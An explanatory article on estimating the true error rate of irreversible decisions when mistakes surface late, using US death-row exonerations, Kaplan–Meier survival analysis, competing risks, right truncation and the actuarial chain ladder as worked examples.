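# Estimating Error Rates in Irreversible Decisions When Mistakes Surface Late

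## Why can the error rate not be found by counting known mistakes?

An irreversible decision is one whose main effect nobody can undo, such as executing a prisoner, withdrawing life support from a patient, or publishing the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system, which anyone can then copy). Each rests on a judgement of fact: that the prisoner committed the murder, that the patient will not recover, or that the model is safe to release. Some of these judgements are wrong, and the people who made them may find out decades later or never. Estimating the error rate means working out what share of all such decisions were wrong when only some of the mistakes are known. Most of the methods come from research on wrongful convictions and from medical statistics.

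A wrongful conviction can go unrecognised for decades, as Glynn Simmons's did. In 1975 an Oklahoma court sentenced Simmons to death for murdering Carolyn Sue Rogers in a liquor store, though he said he had been in Louisiana at the time. Prosecutors relied on a surviving victim who had picked him out of a line-up, but they never told the jury or the defence that she had also picked out other people, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Glynn Simmons Exonerated 48 Years After He Was Sentenced to Death* (2025). His sentence was changed to life imprisonment in 1977, after Supreme Court rulings on capital punishment. He stayed in prison until July 2023, when Judge Amy Palumbo ordered a new trial because of the withheld evidence. By then no physical evidence remained, and witnesses and detectives were dead or unavailable. The district attorney dropped the charges but opposed a finding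 of innocence. Palumbo nevertheless found him innocent in December 2023, 48 years after the conviction, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Oklahoma judge rules a man who spent nearly 50 years in prison* (2023). Simmons died of cancer in October 2026, according to *Oklahoma bears responsibility for exonerated man's cancer death* (Osborne, 2026).

Anyone who had tallied Oklahoma's known mistakes in 2022 would have put his conviction with the sound ones.

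### What counts as an error

From here on, an error means a decision that was wrong about the facts it had to get right, such as whether the defendant in a murder trial committed the murder. A wrongful action is acting when one should not have, such as convicting an innocent person or releasing an unsafe AI system. A wrongful omission is failing to act when one should have, such as acquitting a guilty person or withholding a safe system. One crime can lead to both, since the real culprit usually stays free when a court convicts someone else.

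A procedural error, by contrast, is a flaw in how people reached a decision, which may still have been right. Palumbo's order of July 2023 dealt with a procedural error, the withheld evidence. The prosecutor then said only that she could not prove her case. Palumbo did not deal with a factual error until her December ruling. *Wrongful Convictions* (2023), a review by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, credits Hugo Adam Bedau and Michael Radelet with drawing this distinction in 1987, when they separated the "factually innocent" from the "legally innocent".

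The Death Penalty Information Center has identified more than 600 capital cases in which prosecutorial misconduct led to a reversal or an exoneration, according to Davis Vanguard's *More Than 600 Death Penalty Cases Overturned because of Prosecutorial Misconduct* (2026). An exoneration is an official decision that clears a convicted person, normally after new evidence of innocence. The Center lists only 202 exonerations from death row since 1973, for any reason, so most of the 600 cases established nothing about who committed the crime. A reversal without an exoneration doesn't show that the prisoner was guilty either, because a court that overturns a verdict on procedural grounds often doesn't consider whether the prisoner committed the crime.

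A bad outcome caused by bad luck also does not count as an error. If a surgeon operates on a correctly diagnosed tumour and the patient dies of a rare reaction to the anaesthetic, the surgeon has made no error. Removing a healthy appendix is an error even if the patient recovers well.

### Two rates that people confuse

Suppose that courts try 12,500 people, with the following invented results.

| | Convicted | Acquitted | Total |
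|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 400 (wrongful action) | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Guilty | 9,600 | 900 (wrongful omission) | 10,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,500 | 12,500 |

Of the 10,000 people convicted, 400 are innocent, which is 4%. Those 400 are also 20% of the 2,000 innocent people who stood trial. A governor with execution warrants to sign needs to know the 4% rate, while an innocent person about to stand trial should worry about the 20% rate.

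Neither figure can be used in place of the other, because the share of convicts who are innocent also depends on whom the police bring to court. If the police charged only 1,000 innocent people and the courts still convicted a fifth of them, 200 of the 9,800 convicts would be innocent, or about 2%. The share of wrong convictions would have halved even though the courts were no more accurate. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing the proportion of suspects who are guilty, which researchers on eyewitness evidence call the guilty base rate. The National Institute of Justice points out that nobody knows this proportion.

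Real figures can cause the same confusion. *Souter Passant, Scalia Rampant* (Gross, 2006) notes that in about a quarter of the DNA tests the FBI ran before trial, the crime-scene sample did not match the suspect. That rate is alarming, but it applies to suspects, and the police then cleared most of those who did not match. It does not mean that a quarter of prisoners are innocent.

From here on, the true error rate means the share of all decisions of a given kind that were wrong, whether or not anyone has found out. For the convictions in the table, it is 4%.

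### What a count of known mistakes measures

The detected error rate is the share of all decisions of a given kind that officials have so far recognised as wrong. It relates to the true rate as follows:

detected error rate = (true error rate × detection probability) + false detections

The detection probability is the chance that officials ever recognise a wrong decision as wrong. For a count made on a particular date, it is the chance that they have done so by that date. False detections are right decisions that officials later declare wrong, measured as a share of all decisions.

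If a quarter of the 400 wrong convictions among the 10,000 in the table are discovered, the count of known mistakes is 100 and the detected error rate is 4% × 0.25 = 1%. If officials also clear ten guilty people by mistake, the detected rate rises to 1.1%.

The true error rate cannot be calculated from the detected rate without knowing what share of the errors was found. Leaving false detections aside, a detected rate of 1% is equally consistent with a true rate of 1% if every error was found, 2% if half were found, and 10% if a tenth were found. It shows only that at least 1% of the decisions were wrong. Trends in the detected rate are just as hard to interpret. If innocence projects lost half their funding and found half as many errors, the detected rate would drop to 0.5% even though the number of innocent people convicted had not changed.

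The error rate could be estimated from known mistakes if we knew the probability of detecting a mistake, but measuring that probability directly requires knowing about the errors nobody found. Gross and O'Brien (2008) argue in *Frequency and Predictors of False Conviction* that false convictions are hidden by definition. If a court could tell that a defendant was innocent, it would not have convicted him.

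The number of known mistakes may depend heavily on how closely cases are reviewed. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) reports that death sentences make up less than a tenth of 1% of American prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012, a disproportion of more than 130 to 1. Capital trials may go wrong more often, since the authorities have reason to press on with weak evidence when someone has died. But capital cases also get lawyers and repeated reviews that other convictions do not, and Gross and colleagues regard this as a major reason for the gap. Counting exonerations cannot separate the two explanations. Even for death sentences, the count is well below the study's estimate. Officials had exonerated 1.6% of the people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004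 by the end of 2004, while the study estimates that 4.1% would eventually have been exonerated if all of them had stayed under threat of execution.

### The 0.027% figure

The best-known attempt to turn a count of exonerations into an error rate appears in a Supreme Court opinion in *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), a case about whether a state may require a death sentence when the reasons for and against it are evenly balanced. Justice David Souter, dissenting, pointed to the growing number of exonerations from death row. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in a concurrence, reproduced by FindLaw, by quoting Joshua Marquis, an Oregon district attorney.

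Marquis began with the 340 exonerations from 1989 to 2003 that Matheson, Jacoby and colleagues (2005) had collected in *Exonerations in the United States 1989 Through 2003*. He gave them the benefit of the doubt, supposed that they had missed most of the innocent, and raised the number to 4,000. Then he divided by the 15 million felony convictions of the same period:

4,000 / 15,000,000 = 0.027%

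So the numerator was already more than ten times the known count, which makes the calculation look generous. The raw 340 would have given an error rate of 0.002%. In the terms used above, Marquis assumed a detection probability of 340/4,000, or 8.5%. He offered no evidence for that number and, worse, applied it to every felony, from murder to car theft.

Known exonerations are not a representative sample of felony convictions. Gross, one of the researchers behind the list of 340, answered that 96% of them were for rape and murder, which together make up less than one in fifty felony convictions. The other convictions add millions to the denominator and almost nothing to the numerator, and there are good reasons to think this is because mistakes among them go undetected. DNA rarely helps outside rape cases. Exonerations took ten years on average, and by then most people convicted of burglary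 or drug offenses are long out of prison. About 95% of felony convictions follow a guilty plea, with no evidence presented, and few are reviewed afterwards. Gross thought mistakes were probably more numerous in robbery cases than in rape cases, yet there had been almost no exonerations for robbery.

He compared the calculation to estimating the rate of Lou Gehrig's disease among soldiers of the 1991 Gulf War by dividing their cases by all 26 million living American veterans. Dividing by the 700,000 who served in that war gives a rate 37 times as high.

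Correcting the denominator alone changes the answer enormously. Keep Marquis's 4,000, take the 96% that would be for rape and murder, and divide by one-fiftieth of 15 million:

3,840 / 300,000 ≈ 1.3%

This is not an estimate of the true error rate either, because the 4,000 was a guess, and Gross offered the factor of fifty only "for starts". The list of 340 also left out at least 135 people cleared in mass exonerations and more than 70 defendants from a series of childcare abuse prosecutions, and Matheson and colleagues wrote that they could not come close to estimating the total. Seven years later, in *How Many False Convictions are There?*, Gross (2013) tentatively put the rate for serious violent felonies between 1% and 5%, and said that ignorance about the rate for lesser crimes was "untouched".

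Scalia had a stronger argument about false detections. He named two men on the list whom he believed guilty. One was Jay Smith, a school principal with three death sentences, whom the state could not retry because of prosecutorial misconduct. A federal appeals court later said it remained convinced of his guilt. Gross replied that the study defined exoneration by its legal outcome and had warned that a few of those listed might be guilty. Scalia's objection is fair, but removing two cases from 340 would lower the count by only 0.6%, while using the wrong denominator lowers the rate about fiftyfold.

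In *Counting the Guilty*, Marquis (2008) thought that the system might well be right about 99.973% of the time, and asked what would have to be given up to do better. The question is reasonable, but nobody can judge whether reducing errors is worth the sacrifice by using a figure that leaves most of them out.

### How errors escape the count

A count of known mistakes misses errors that have not surfaced yet. Gross and colleagues report that exonerations of people sentenced to death since 1973 came one to 33 years after conviction, so a count made this year can include only a few of last year's mistakes.

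Other mistakes stay unknown because nobody looked for them. Most convicted people have no lawyer once the case is over, and appeals seldom concern guilt. Wrongful omissions are investigated even less. American law forbids a second trial after an acquittal, so officials have little reason to identify the 900 guilty people in the table's "acquitted" column.

Some irreversible decisions destroy the evidence that would show they were mistaken. When a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, nobody can observe whether she would have woken. An execution leaves behind the case file and occasionally a testable sample. In 2006, for example, a DNA test confirmed the guilt of Roger Coleman, whom Virginia had executed in 1992 amid wide doubts. But an execution also removes the person with the strongest reason to reopen the case, and Gross observed that no generally available procedure exists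 for exonerating the dead. Scalia argued that if a state had recently executed an innocent person, opponents of the death penalty would have made the name famous. This in effect assumes a detection probability close to 100%. Texas executed Tommy Lee Walker in 1956 for a rape and murder in Dallas. According to REVOLT's *Tommy Lee Walker cleared after execution*, county officials formally exonerated him in January 2026, after his son asked them to.

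Finally, the check itself can be wrong. Walker's appeal made twelve claims of error, but the court rejected it in 1955 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following January, according to the Innocence Project's *Tommy Lee Walker*. A researcher who treated failed appeals as proof of guilt would have counted his conviction as correct. Checks can also clear guilty people, though Gross and colleagues knew of only one death-row exoneration that had needed reclassifying for that reason. DNA analysis is more reliable than any other forensic method, but the National Institute of Justice cites cases in which laboratory errors or stray traces of DNA helped convict the wrong person.

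## How many errors would surface if every case stayed under scrutiny?

One way to allow for mistakes that surface late is to count only old cases. Gross and O'Brien did so in 2008 and found that 2.3% of the death sentences imposed from 1973 through 1989 had ended in exoneration by the end of 2004. But this method excludes every recent case, and it doesn't account for prisoners whose cases stop getting scrutiny. A prisoner whose death sentence is reduced to life imprisonment usually loses his lawyers, and if he is innocent, the mistake will probably never be discovered.

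In 2014 Gross and O'Brien, working with the biostatisticians Chen Hu and Edward Kennedy, used survival analysis to estimate how many people sentenced to death would eventually be exonerated if all of them stayed under threat of execution indefinitely.

### Waiting times and unfinished cases

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, such as the time until a patient dies or a court recognises a wrongful conviction. For each case, the analyst records how long observation lasted and whether it ended with the event of interest. If it ended for another reason, the case is censored, meaning that observation stopped before any error came to light. A prisoner who arrived on death row in 2003 is censored after one year if the study closes in 2004. One who dies of a heart attack in his sixth year is censored at six years.

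Nobody knows whether a censored case was an error. Counting all such cases as correct decisions makes the error rate too low. Leaving them out is worse, because then only the exonerations remain and the rate is 100%. The estimator that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 uses each case for exactly as long as it was under observation:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … 

The product has one factor for each moment up to time t at which somebody was exonerated. In each factor, d is the number of people exonerated at that moment and n is the number still under observation just before it. S(t) is the estimated chance that a prisoner has not been exonerated after t years, so 1 − S(t) is the cumulative chance of exoneration.

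### Ten cases by hand

Take ten invented prisoners, all under sentence of death.

| Prisoner | Years observed | How observation ended |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Resentenced to life |
| B | 3 | Exonerated |
| C | 4 | Study closed |
| D | 5 | Died of illness |
| E | 6 | Exonerated |
| F | 7 | Executed |
| G | 8 | Study closed |
| H | 10 | Exonerated |
| I | 12 | Resentenced to life |
| J | 15 | Study closed |

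A has already left by year 3, when B is exonerated, which reduces the number of prisoners from nine to eight. C and D leave by year 6, when E's exoneration reduces the number from six to five. Only H, I and J remain in year 10, when H is exonerated.

8/9 × 5/6 × 2/3 = 0.494

The cumulative chance of exoneration is therefore 1 − 0.494, or about 51%, although only three of the ten prisoners (30%) were exonerated.

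The extra 21 points come from the people who left early. Each prisoner starts with a weight of one case, and whenever someone is censored, each remaining prisoner takes an equal share of that person's weight. B ends up counting as 1.1 cases, E as 1.5 and H as 2.5, which makes 5.1 out of ten. H counts for more than twice as much as B because so few people were left by year 10, which is why estimates for late years are fragile.

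Sharing out the weights also makes sense only if the people who left were as likely to be cleared eventually as those who stayed, an assumption statisticians call independent censoring. The 51% estimate is too low if a judge resentenced A because she doubted his guilt, since he was then more likely than the others to be cleared. It is too high if the state executed F because the evidence against him was overwhelming.

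### 7,482 death sentences

Gross and colleagues applied this method to everyone sentenced to death in the United States from January 1973 through December 2004. They used federal records to determine when and how each person left death row, and the Death Penalty Information Center's list to identify exonerations.

| Status at the end of 2004 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |
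| Removed from death row, not exonerated | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died on death row from other causes | 298 | 4.0% |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |

"Survival" here means staying in prison without being exonerated, so exoneration takes the place of death in a medical study. Newsweek's *How many are sentenced to death in the United States* reports that Gross explained the idea by comparing it to malaria. Some patients get treatment at some point, which lowers their risk of dying, and an epidemiologist may want to know how many would have died if no one had been treated. Removal from death row is the "treatment" because it lowers a prisoner's chance of exoneration.

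To test that premise, the researchers had to decide which exonerations had happened under threat of execution. They counted any case in which the successful proceedings began while the prisoner was on death row. John Thompson, whom Louisiana sentenced to death in 1985, asked for a new trial in 2001, but his sentence was only reduced to life imprisonment. He appealed and was acquitted in 2003. His exoneration counts as under threat because he was on death row when he started the process. By this rule, 107 of the 117 exonerations were under threat, even though more than a third of all the prisoners had by then been resentenced.

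Next, they compared exoneration rates on and off death row at equal times since conviction, using a Cox model, a standard regression for waiting times. They counted each prisoner as on death row until removal and off it afterwards. The rate off death row was about one-eighth of the rate on it (ratio 0.131, 95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.266). The ratio alone doesn't prove that lost scrutiny was the cause, since the two groups might also have contained different proportions of innocent people, but it does show that combining them would be a mistake.

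The Kaplan–Meier calculation then included people only while they were under threat. After 21.4 years, the cumulative chance of exoneration was 4.1%, with a 95% interval from 2.8% to 5.2%.

Only 216 prisoners had been on death row for longer than 21.4 years, so one exoneration at that point adds about 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, while one in the first year adds about 0.01. The published interval accounts for this kind of chance variation, but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

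### What the 4.1% refers to

The figure describes a hypothetical population in which prisoners leave death row only by exoneration. For the 7,482 real prisoners, it would mean about 307 exonerations, compared with the 117 that had occurred. Treating it as the true error rate means assuming that long scrutiny on death row finds every innocent person (a detection probability of 100%) and never clears a guilty one.

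The 4.1% estimate is easily mistaken for a rate of wrongful execution. Scientific American's *Many Prisoners on Death Row are Wrongfully Convicted* reported that at least 340 people "would have been put to death unjustly" since 1973. The 4.1% rate implies that about that many people were wrongly sentenced to death, but most people sentenced to death are never executed.

Campaigners in Ohio use a different ratio. WVXU's *Advocates say Ohio ‘can’t ignore’ ratio of executed to exonerated death row* (2026) reports that the state has executed 56 men since 1981 and cleared 12, or roughly one exoneration for every five executions. Both numbers count ways of leaving death row, so the ratio isn't an error rate. If Ohio had executed half as many people, the number of exonerations per execution would double without any additional wrongful convictions.

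### Are the people who leave death row more likely to be innocent?

The weakest assumption behind the 4.1% estimate is that leaving death row is unrelated to innocence. This is plausible for prisoners who died of natural causes or suicide and for those sentenced only recently, but Gross and colleagues reject it for prisoners who were executed or resentenced. They expect fewer innocent people among the executed because everyone involved takes more care as an execution date approaches, and more among the resentenced because judges and governors openly treat doubts about guilt as a reason to spare someone's life.

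These two biases push the estimate in opposite directions. To see which is larger, the researchers used the method of competing risks, which are events that prevent the event of interest from happening. The analyst records resentencing as a separate outcome, rather than treating a resentenced prisoner as censored and passing his weight to the others. Suppose that in the ten-case example A, F and I would never have been exonerated even if they had stayed. They keep their own weights, and the analyst shares out only those of C, D, G and J. B then contributes 10.0 points, E 13.3 and H 17.8, and the cumulative chance falls from 51% to 41%.

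In the real data, 2.2% of prisoners (interval 1.7% to 2.7%) would be exonerated under threat within 21.4 years, 23.8% would be executed and 48.3% resentenced. So 2.2% is the answer if nobody who was executed or resentenced had any chance of being cleared. For other assumptions, the formula is:

2.2% + 23.8% × (chance for the executed) + 48.3% × (chance for the resentenced)

Both chances are hypothetical because they refer to what would have happened if these people had stayed on death row. Gross and colleagues set the chance for the executed at zero throughout. The table shows how the total then varies with the chance for the resentenced. The 3.3% comes from putting the average chance into their formula, and the other totals are theirs.

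| Assumed chance for the resentenced | Total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% |
| 2.2% (the average) | 3.3% |
| 3.9% (1.77 times the average) | 4.1% |
| 4.4% (twice the average) | 4.4% |

The last row comes to 4.3% when calculated from the rounded inputs, but the paper prints 4.4%, with an interval from 3.4% to 5.3%. Gross and colleagues consider "twice the average" reasonable and conclude that 4.1% is conservative.

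"Twice the average" is a less bold assumption than it sounds, because removals have already held that average down to 2.2%. A better comparison is with the assumption implicit in the Kaplan–Meier method. For the estimate to rise from 2.2% to 4.1%, the executed and resentenced together must have had an average chance of exoneration of about 2.6% had they stayed under scrutiny. If the executed had no chance, the resentenced would need 3.9%, at most one and a half times as much. That isn't an extravagant assumption, but the support offered for it is mainly anecdotal.

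Virginia sentenced Justin Wolfe to death in 2002 on the word of one witness, who later recanted. A federal judge found misconduct by the prosecutors and ordered a new trial, but in 2016 Wolfe took a plea deal for up to 41 years to avoid another death sentence. Boston 25 News' *Judge vacates Virginia man's murder conviction; he walks free after 25 years* reports that a judge has now thrown out the murder conviction, while Wolfe pleaded guilty to marijuana and robbery charges. Prosecutors with a weak case have a reason to offer such a deal, and a prisoner facing execution has a strong reason to accept it even if he is innocent.

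Other removals from death row have little to do with guilt. Glynn Simmons left in 1977 because of Supreme Court rulings that affected many prisoners at once. A clemency grant in California spared 50 veterans, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *A Veterans Day Review* (2026). A grant on that scale is unlikely to reflect doubts about each man's conviction. People who leave this way should have roughly average prospects of exoneration if their cases stay under scrutiny.

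One could also argue that the resentenced are *less* likely to be innocent. When an appeals court overturns a capital conviction, the prosecutor can drop the case or pursue it again. Prosecutors will more often drop the weak cases, which then count as exonerations, and win new convictions in the strong ones. The resentenced group would therefore include people whose cases had held up under a second review. If this sorting lowered their chance of innocence to the average, the estimate would be 3.3%.

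So the check makes it plausible that 4.1% is too low rather than too high, but doesn't prove it. A reviewer of the paper proposed another model, in which only some prisoners ever get a serious campaign on their behalf. Gross and colleagues agreed it would be a valuable test but said it needed more complete data.

### Guilty people who were exonerated, and innocent people who were not

The other objection is to the exonerations themselves. Dudley Sharp, a campaigner for the death penalty, argues that the estimate rests on a misleading database kept by an anti-death-penalty organisation, the Death Penalty Information Center (Sharp, in *The 4.1% "Innocent" on Death Row*). His tone is polemical, but he raises a real issue. To enter the list, a person sentenced to death must later have been acquitted, had all charges dropped, or received a full pardon based on evidence of innocence. An acquittal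 or a dropped charge may mean only that the state can no longer prove its case. Richard Dieter, then the Center's director, accepted this in a reply reprinted with *Innocence*, the Center's list as of June 2015. He wrote that the list records what courts and prosecutors decided and makes no "god-like determination" of what happened. By then the Center had removed two names, Timothy Hennis and James Cochran, after further research and developments.

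Gross and colleagues simulated how their estimate would change if some of the exonerated were in fact guilty. It would fall from 4.1% to 3.7% if 10% were guilty, and to 3.3% if 20% were. The relationship is linear, so about half of the exonerated would have to be guilty for the estimate to fall to 2%.

Assuming a uniform 10% may be too favorable, though. Late exonerations carry the most weight in a Kaplan–Meier estimate and are also the most likely to have resulted from lost evidence. A federal court vacated Larry Roberts's California conviction in 2024, 41 years after his death sentence, and the state said a retrial was not feasible because many witnesses were old or dead. One witness against him had admitted perjury, so he may well be innocent. But if guilty people were concentrated among cases as old as his, the estimate would fall by more than the simulation indicates.

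Innocent people who have not been cleared have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. The study counts all 216 prisoners who had spent more than 21.4 years on death row as guilty. In the calculation, they represent the 95.9% of the hypothetical population that is never exonerated, so each accounts for about 0.4 percentage points. If one of them were innocent, that would cancel out the effect of 10% of the exonerated being guilty, and two would more than offset 20%.

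Death row has almost certainly held innocent people past the 21.4-year mark. Daniel Gwynn, convicted in 1995, was still under sentence of death in 2024, when Philadelphia's prosecutors had his charges dismissed after their own review found that key details of his confession contradicted the physical evidence. Elwood Jones spent 27 years on Ohio's death row before a prosecutor who was no longer convinced of his guilt dropped the case in December 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Description of Innocence Cases*. Both men would have been counted as guilty at 21.4 years. Such late exonerations are the best reason to think that 4.1% understates the true error rate, and a stronger one than the argument about resentencing.

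### Why it does not apply to executed prisoners or other crimes

The 4.1% estimate applies to people at the moment of sentencing. Decades of appeals, clemency petitions and reversals follow, many of which remove doubtful cases before execution. Gross and colleagues therefore refuse to apply the rate to the 1,320 executions carried out between 1977 and the time of the study. Doing so would imply that 54 innocent people were put to death, which they say they do not believe has happened. They think it all but certain that several of the 1,320 were innocent, but they give no rate.

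For their calculation, they made the deliberately low assumption that no executed prisoner would have been cleared. Jones could easily have been a counterexample. Governor Mike DeWine postponed his execution, as he has every one scheduled in Ohio since January 2019. "If they had the drugs, I would be dead," Jones told reporters in 2026, according to WVXU. Had the execution gone ahead, he would have been counted as an executed prisoner with no exoneration.

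The estimate doesn't carry over to other crimes either. A rate applies to a reference class, the group of decisions for which it was estimated, and in this case that is American death sentences from 1973 to 2004. Police and courts handle a capital murder very differently from a burglary. Gross and colleagues suspect that false convictions are more common in murder cases, but they say that no data confirm or refute this. (Estimates for other crimes exist, and they rest on different methods.)

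Defendants convicted of capital murder but not sentenced to death are the group most similar to those who are, but even they probably have a different rate of wrongful conviction. Most capital murder convictions do not lead to a death sentence. In the studies that the paper cites, 49% of these defendants were sentenced to death in Missouri, 31% in New Jersey and 29% in Philadelphia. Interviews with jurors indicate that lingering doubt about guilt is the best available predictor of a life sentence. If those doubts have any basis, a larger share of the defendants who were spared a death sentence are innocent. Those defendants also get far less help after the trial.

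### The record since 2004

Officials are still clearing people from the study's cohort. In July 2026, a Delaware judge ordered a certificate of innocence for Jermaine Wright, raising the national count of death-row exonerations since 1973 from 202 to 203. Wright was sentenced to death in 1992 and pleaded no contest to a lesser charge in 2016 to get out of prison, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Jermaine “Marlow” Wright, Former Delaware Death Row Prisoner, is 203rd Person Exonerated* (2026).

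All 15 people exonerated from 2021 through 2026 received their death sentences between 1975 and 2004, within the study's years. Based on the dates on the Center's lists, between 160 and 193 of the 7,482 have now been cleared, or 2.1% to 2.6%, up from 1.6% at the end of 2004.

These figures can't confirm or refute the 4.1%, because most of the cohort did not stay on death row. They do allow a rough check on the 2.2%, the competing-risks estimate of the share exonerated under threat within 21.4 years if removals continue as before. The last of the 7,482 reached 21.4 years around May 2026. The estimate implies about 165 exonerations, with a range of 127 to 202 based on the ends of its interval. The actual total looks similar, but it includes people the 2.2% leaves out, such as Simmons, cleared long after leaving death row, and Gwynn, cleared after 29 years. Without such cases, the total is probably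 somewhat below 165, though not clearly outside the range.

A shortfall would not be surprising. Only people sentenced in the 1970s and early 1980s had been on death row for 20 years by 2004, so the late part of the curve comes entirely from them. If exonerations are rarer among people sentenced in the 1990s, both the 2.2% and the 4.1% are a little high for the cohort as a whole. The pace of exonerations has slowed. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence By the Numbers* (2019) gives an average of 4.29 a year for 2000 to 2020, and the 15 since then come to about 2.5 a year. The count doesn't show whether fewer mistakes are left to find or fewer people are looking for them.

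Six of those 15 had left death row years before they were exonerated, compared with ten of the 117 in the original study. A larger share is expected because much of the cohort has left death row by now. But the increase may also mean that prisoners serving life sentences get more help than they used to, in which case the one-eighth ratio no longer holds. Robert Melock, who was resentenced to 85 years in 1993, was released in 2023 as a result of a review by a unit in the prosecutor's office, during which his lawyers found evidence that had never been disclosed.

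The group under the closest scrutiny, people on death row, is shrinking. Davis Vanguard's *American Juries Continue to Reject Death Penalty as States Expand Secrecy* (2026) reports that death row fell below 2,000 people by June 2026, from a peak of 3,726 in 2001, and that the Department of Justice wants shorter filing deadlines and less federal review in capital appeals. The changes the Department wants would leave less time for errors to surface in capital cases, where they surface most often.

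Some cases are still undecided. In June 2026 the Louisiana Supreme Court threw out the murder conviction of Jimmie Duncan, who had spent 27 years on death row, because a human could not have made the supposed bite marks on the victim. ProPublica's *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man* reports that the district attorney still says Duncan is guilty and has until June 2027 to decide whether to retry him. Duncan is not counted among the 203.

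## Why do recent decisions look safer than older ones?

Every exoneration from death row since 2017 has involved a sentence at least ten years old, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. A chart of known errors by year of sentencing would therefore show none for the past decade. Courts may have become more careful, but the chart would look much the same if they hadn't, because recent mistakes have had little time to surface.

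The time from a wrong decision to its official recognition is the detection lag. When lags are long, recent decisions have a lower detected error rate than older ones, even if the true error rate is steady or rising. The people who count errors also learn of some discoveries late. The National Registry of Exonerations' *April 2025 newsletter* (2025) reports 147 exonerations in 2024, plus 49 from earlier years that the Registry had only just added.

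### Projecting the errors still to surface

Insurers have a similar problem. At the end of each year, they have to estimate how much they owe for accidents that have happened but haven't been reported yet. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) describes the chain ladder as the most widely used technique for this purpose outside life insurance. It assumes that claims from recent years will grow with age in the same proportions as claims from older years did.

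The method works equally well on errors. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 irreversible decisions a year and has these invented results at the end of 2026.

| Year of decision | Errors known after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 2024 | 12 | 24 | |
| 2025 | 14 | | |

The number of mistakes found within a year of the decision rose from 10 to 12 to 14 over the three years, which suggests the agency is getting worse. The latest totals of 25, 24 and 14 make it seem to be improving because mistakes in the older decisions have had more time to surface.

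The chain ladder turns this comparison into a forecast. For each step in age, it divides one column by the column before it, using only the years with figures in both:

year 1 to year 2: (20 + 24) / (10 + 12) = 2

year 2 to year 3: 25 / 20 = 1.25

Multiplying the latest totals by the factors still ahead of them gives the projected number of errors known after three years:

2024: 24 × 1.25 = 30

2025: 14 × 2 × 1.25 = 35

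So the totals rise from 25 to 30 to 35, and the detected error rate at three years goes from 2.5% to 3.5%.

The last figure is sensitive to small changes in the first-year count, because each error found that year adds 2.5 to the projection. If first-year discoveries averaged ten and occurred independently, chance alone would produce 14 or more in about one year in seven. The projection also leaves out errors that surface after more than three years or never surface.

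### Lags measured from found errors alone

Pooling all the errors found so far overstates how quickly errors surface. Of the 63 errors in the table, inspectors found 36 in the first year after the decision, 22 in the second and five in the third, so 57% appear to surface within a year. But among the 2023 decisions, the only ones with three full years of observation, inspectors found ten of the 25 errors in the first year, or 40%. Using the 57% figure would project about 25 errors for 2025, the same as for 2023, and would miss the deterioration.

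The shortcut fails because of right truncation, meaning a case enters the data only if the event has happened by the time of the count. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. A patient who fell ill on 31 March would be in that sample only if they died in less than five days. Patients who fell ill that week but died later were missing, so the average time from illness to death looked shorter than it was.

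Truncation is worse than censoring because an error that nobody has found is missing from the data, and an ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate cannot account for it. A censored prisoner is still in the data, though their eventual outcome is unknown.

Seaman and colleagues describe a version of that estimator that starts at the longest lag and works backwards. In the table, 20 of the 25 errors from 2023 (80%) had surfaced by the second year. Of the 44 errors from 2023 and 2024 that had surfaced by the second year, 22 (50%) had surfaced in the first. Multiplying the two percentages gives the correct share of errors that surface in the first year, 40%. They are the reciprocals of the chain ladder's factors, 1.25 and 2. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) derives the chain ladder by treating truncated delays as missing data.

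No calculation of this kind can show how many errors take longer to surface than the period of observation. The table looks the same whether a fifth of all errors surface after year three or none do. Fitting a smooth curve and extending it doesn't solve the problem, because the data can test the curve only within the period observed. Seaman and colleagues warn that some cases may have much longer delays than the rest. Glynn Simmons's delay of 48 years, for example, would fall far outside the data used to fit a curve to the first ten years.

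The bias can be large enough to matter in practice. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an estimate of the average time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms in early 2020, which rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction for truncation. The uncorrected figures implied that a ten-day quarantine would cover 99% of cases, while the corrected figures implied that it would take 14 days. When cases are multiplying quickly, the estimated average delay can be as much as 50% too short because so many of the cases are recent.

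A shrinking number of cases has the opposite effect, which may help explain why the average wait before exoneration from death row roughly tripled in twenty years, reaching 38.7 years in 2024. The Death Penalty Information Center accepts that some increase was inevitable, because its earliest case dates from 1963, so nobody exonerated in 1973 could have waited more than ten years. It argues that the average would have levelled off if courts found mistakes promptly, and it blames restrictions on appeals and resistance from officials. But new death sentences also fell from nearly 300 a year in the 1990s to fewer than 50 a year since 2015. Fewer recent sentences mean fewer recent mistakes to find, so old cases dominate the average. The Center mentions this decline as a possible contributor, and it could raise the average even if courts took no longer to recognise mistakes in newer sentences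 than in older ones.

### When the projection fails

The chain ladder works only if the pattern of discovery stays the same. Actuaries know that it often doesn't, and they rarely use the method's results without adjustment, according to *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (Marais and Grove, 2026). The reasons for adjusting include court backlogs, one-off events and changes in the business an insurer takes on.

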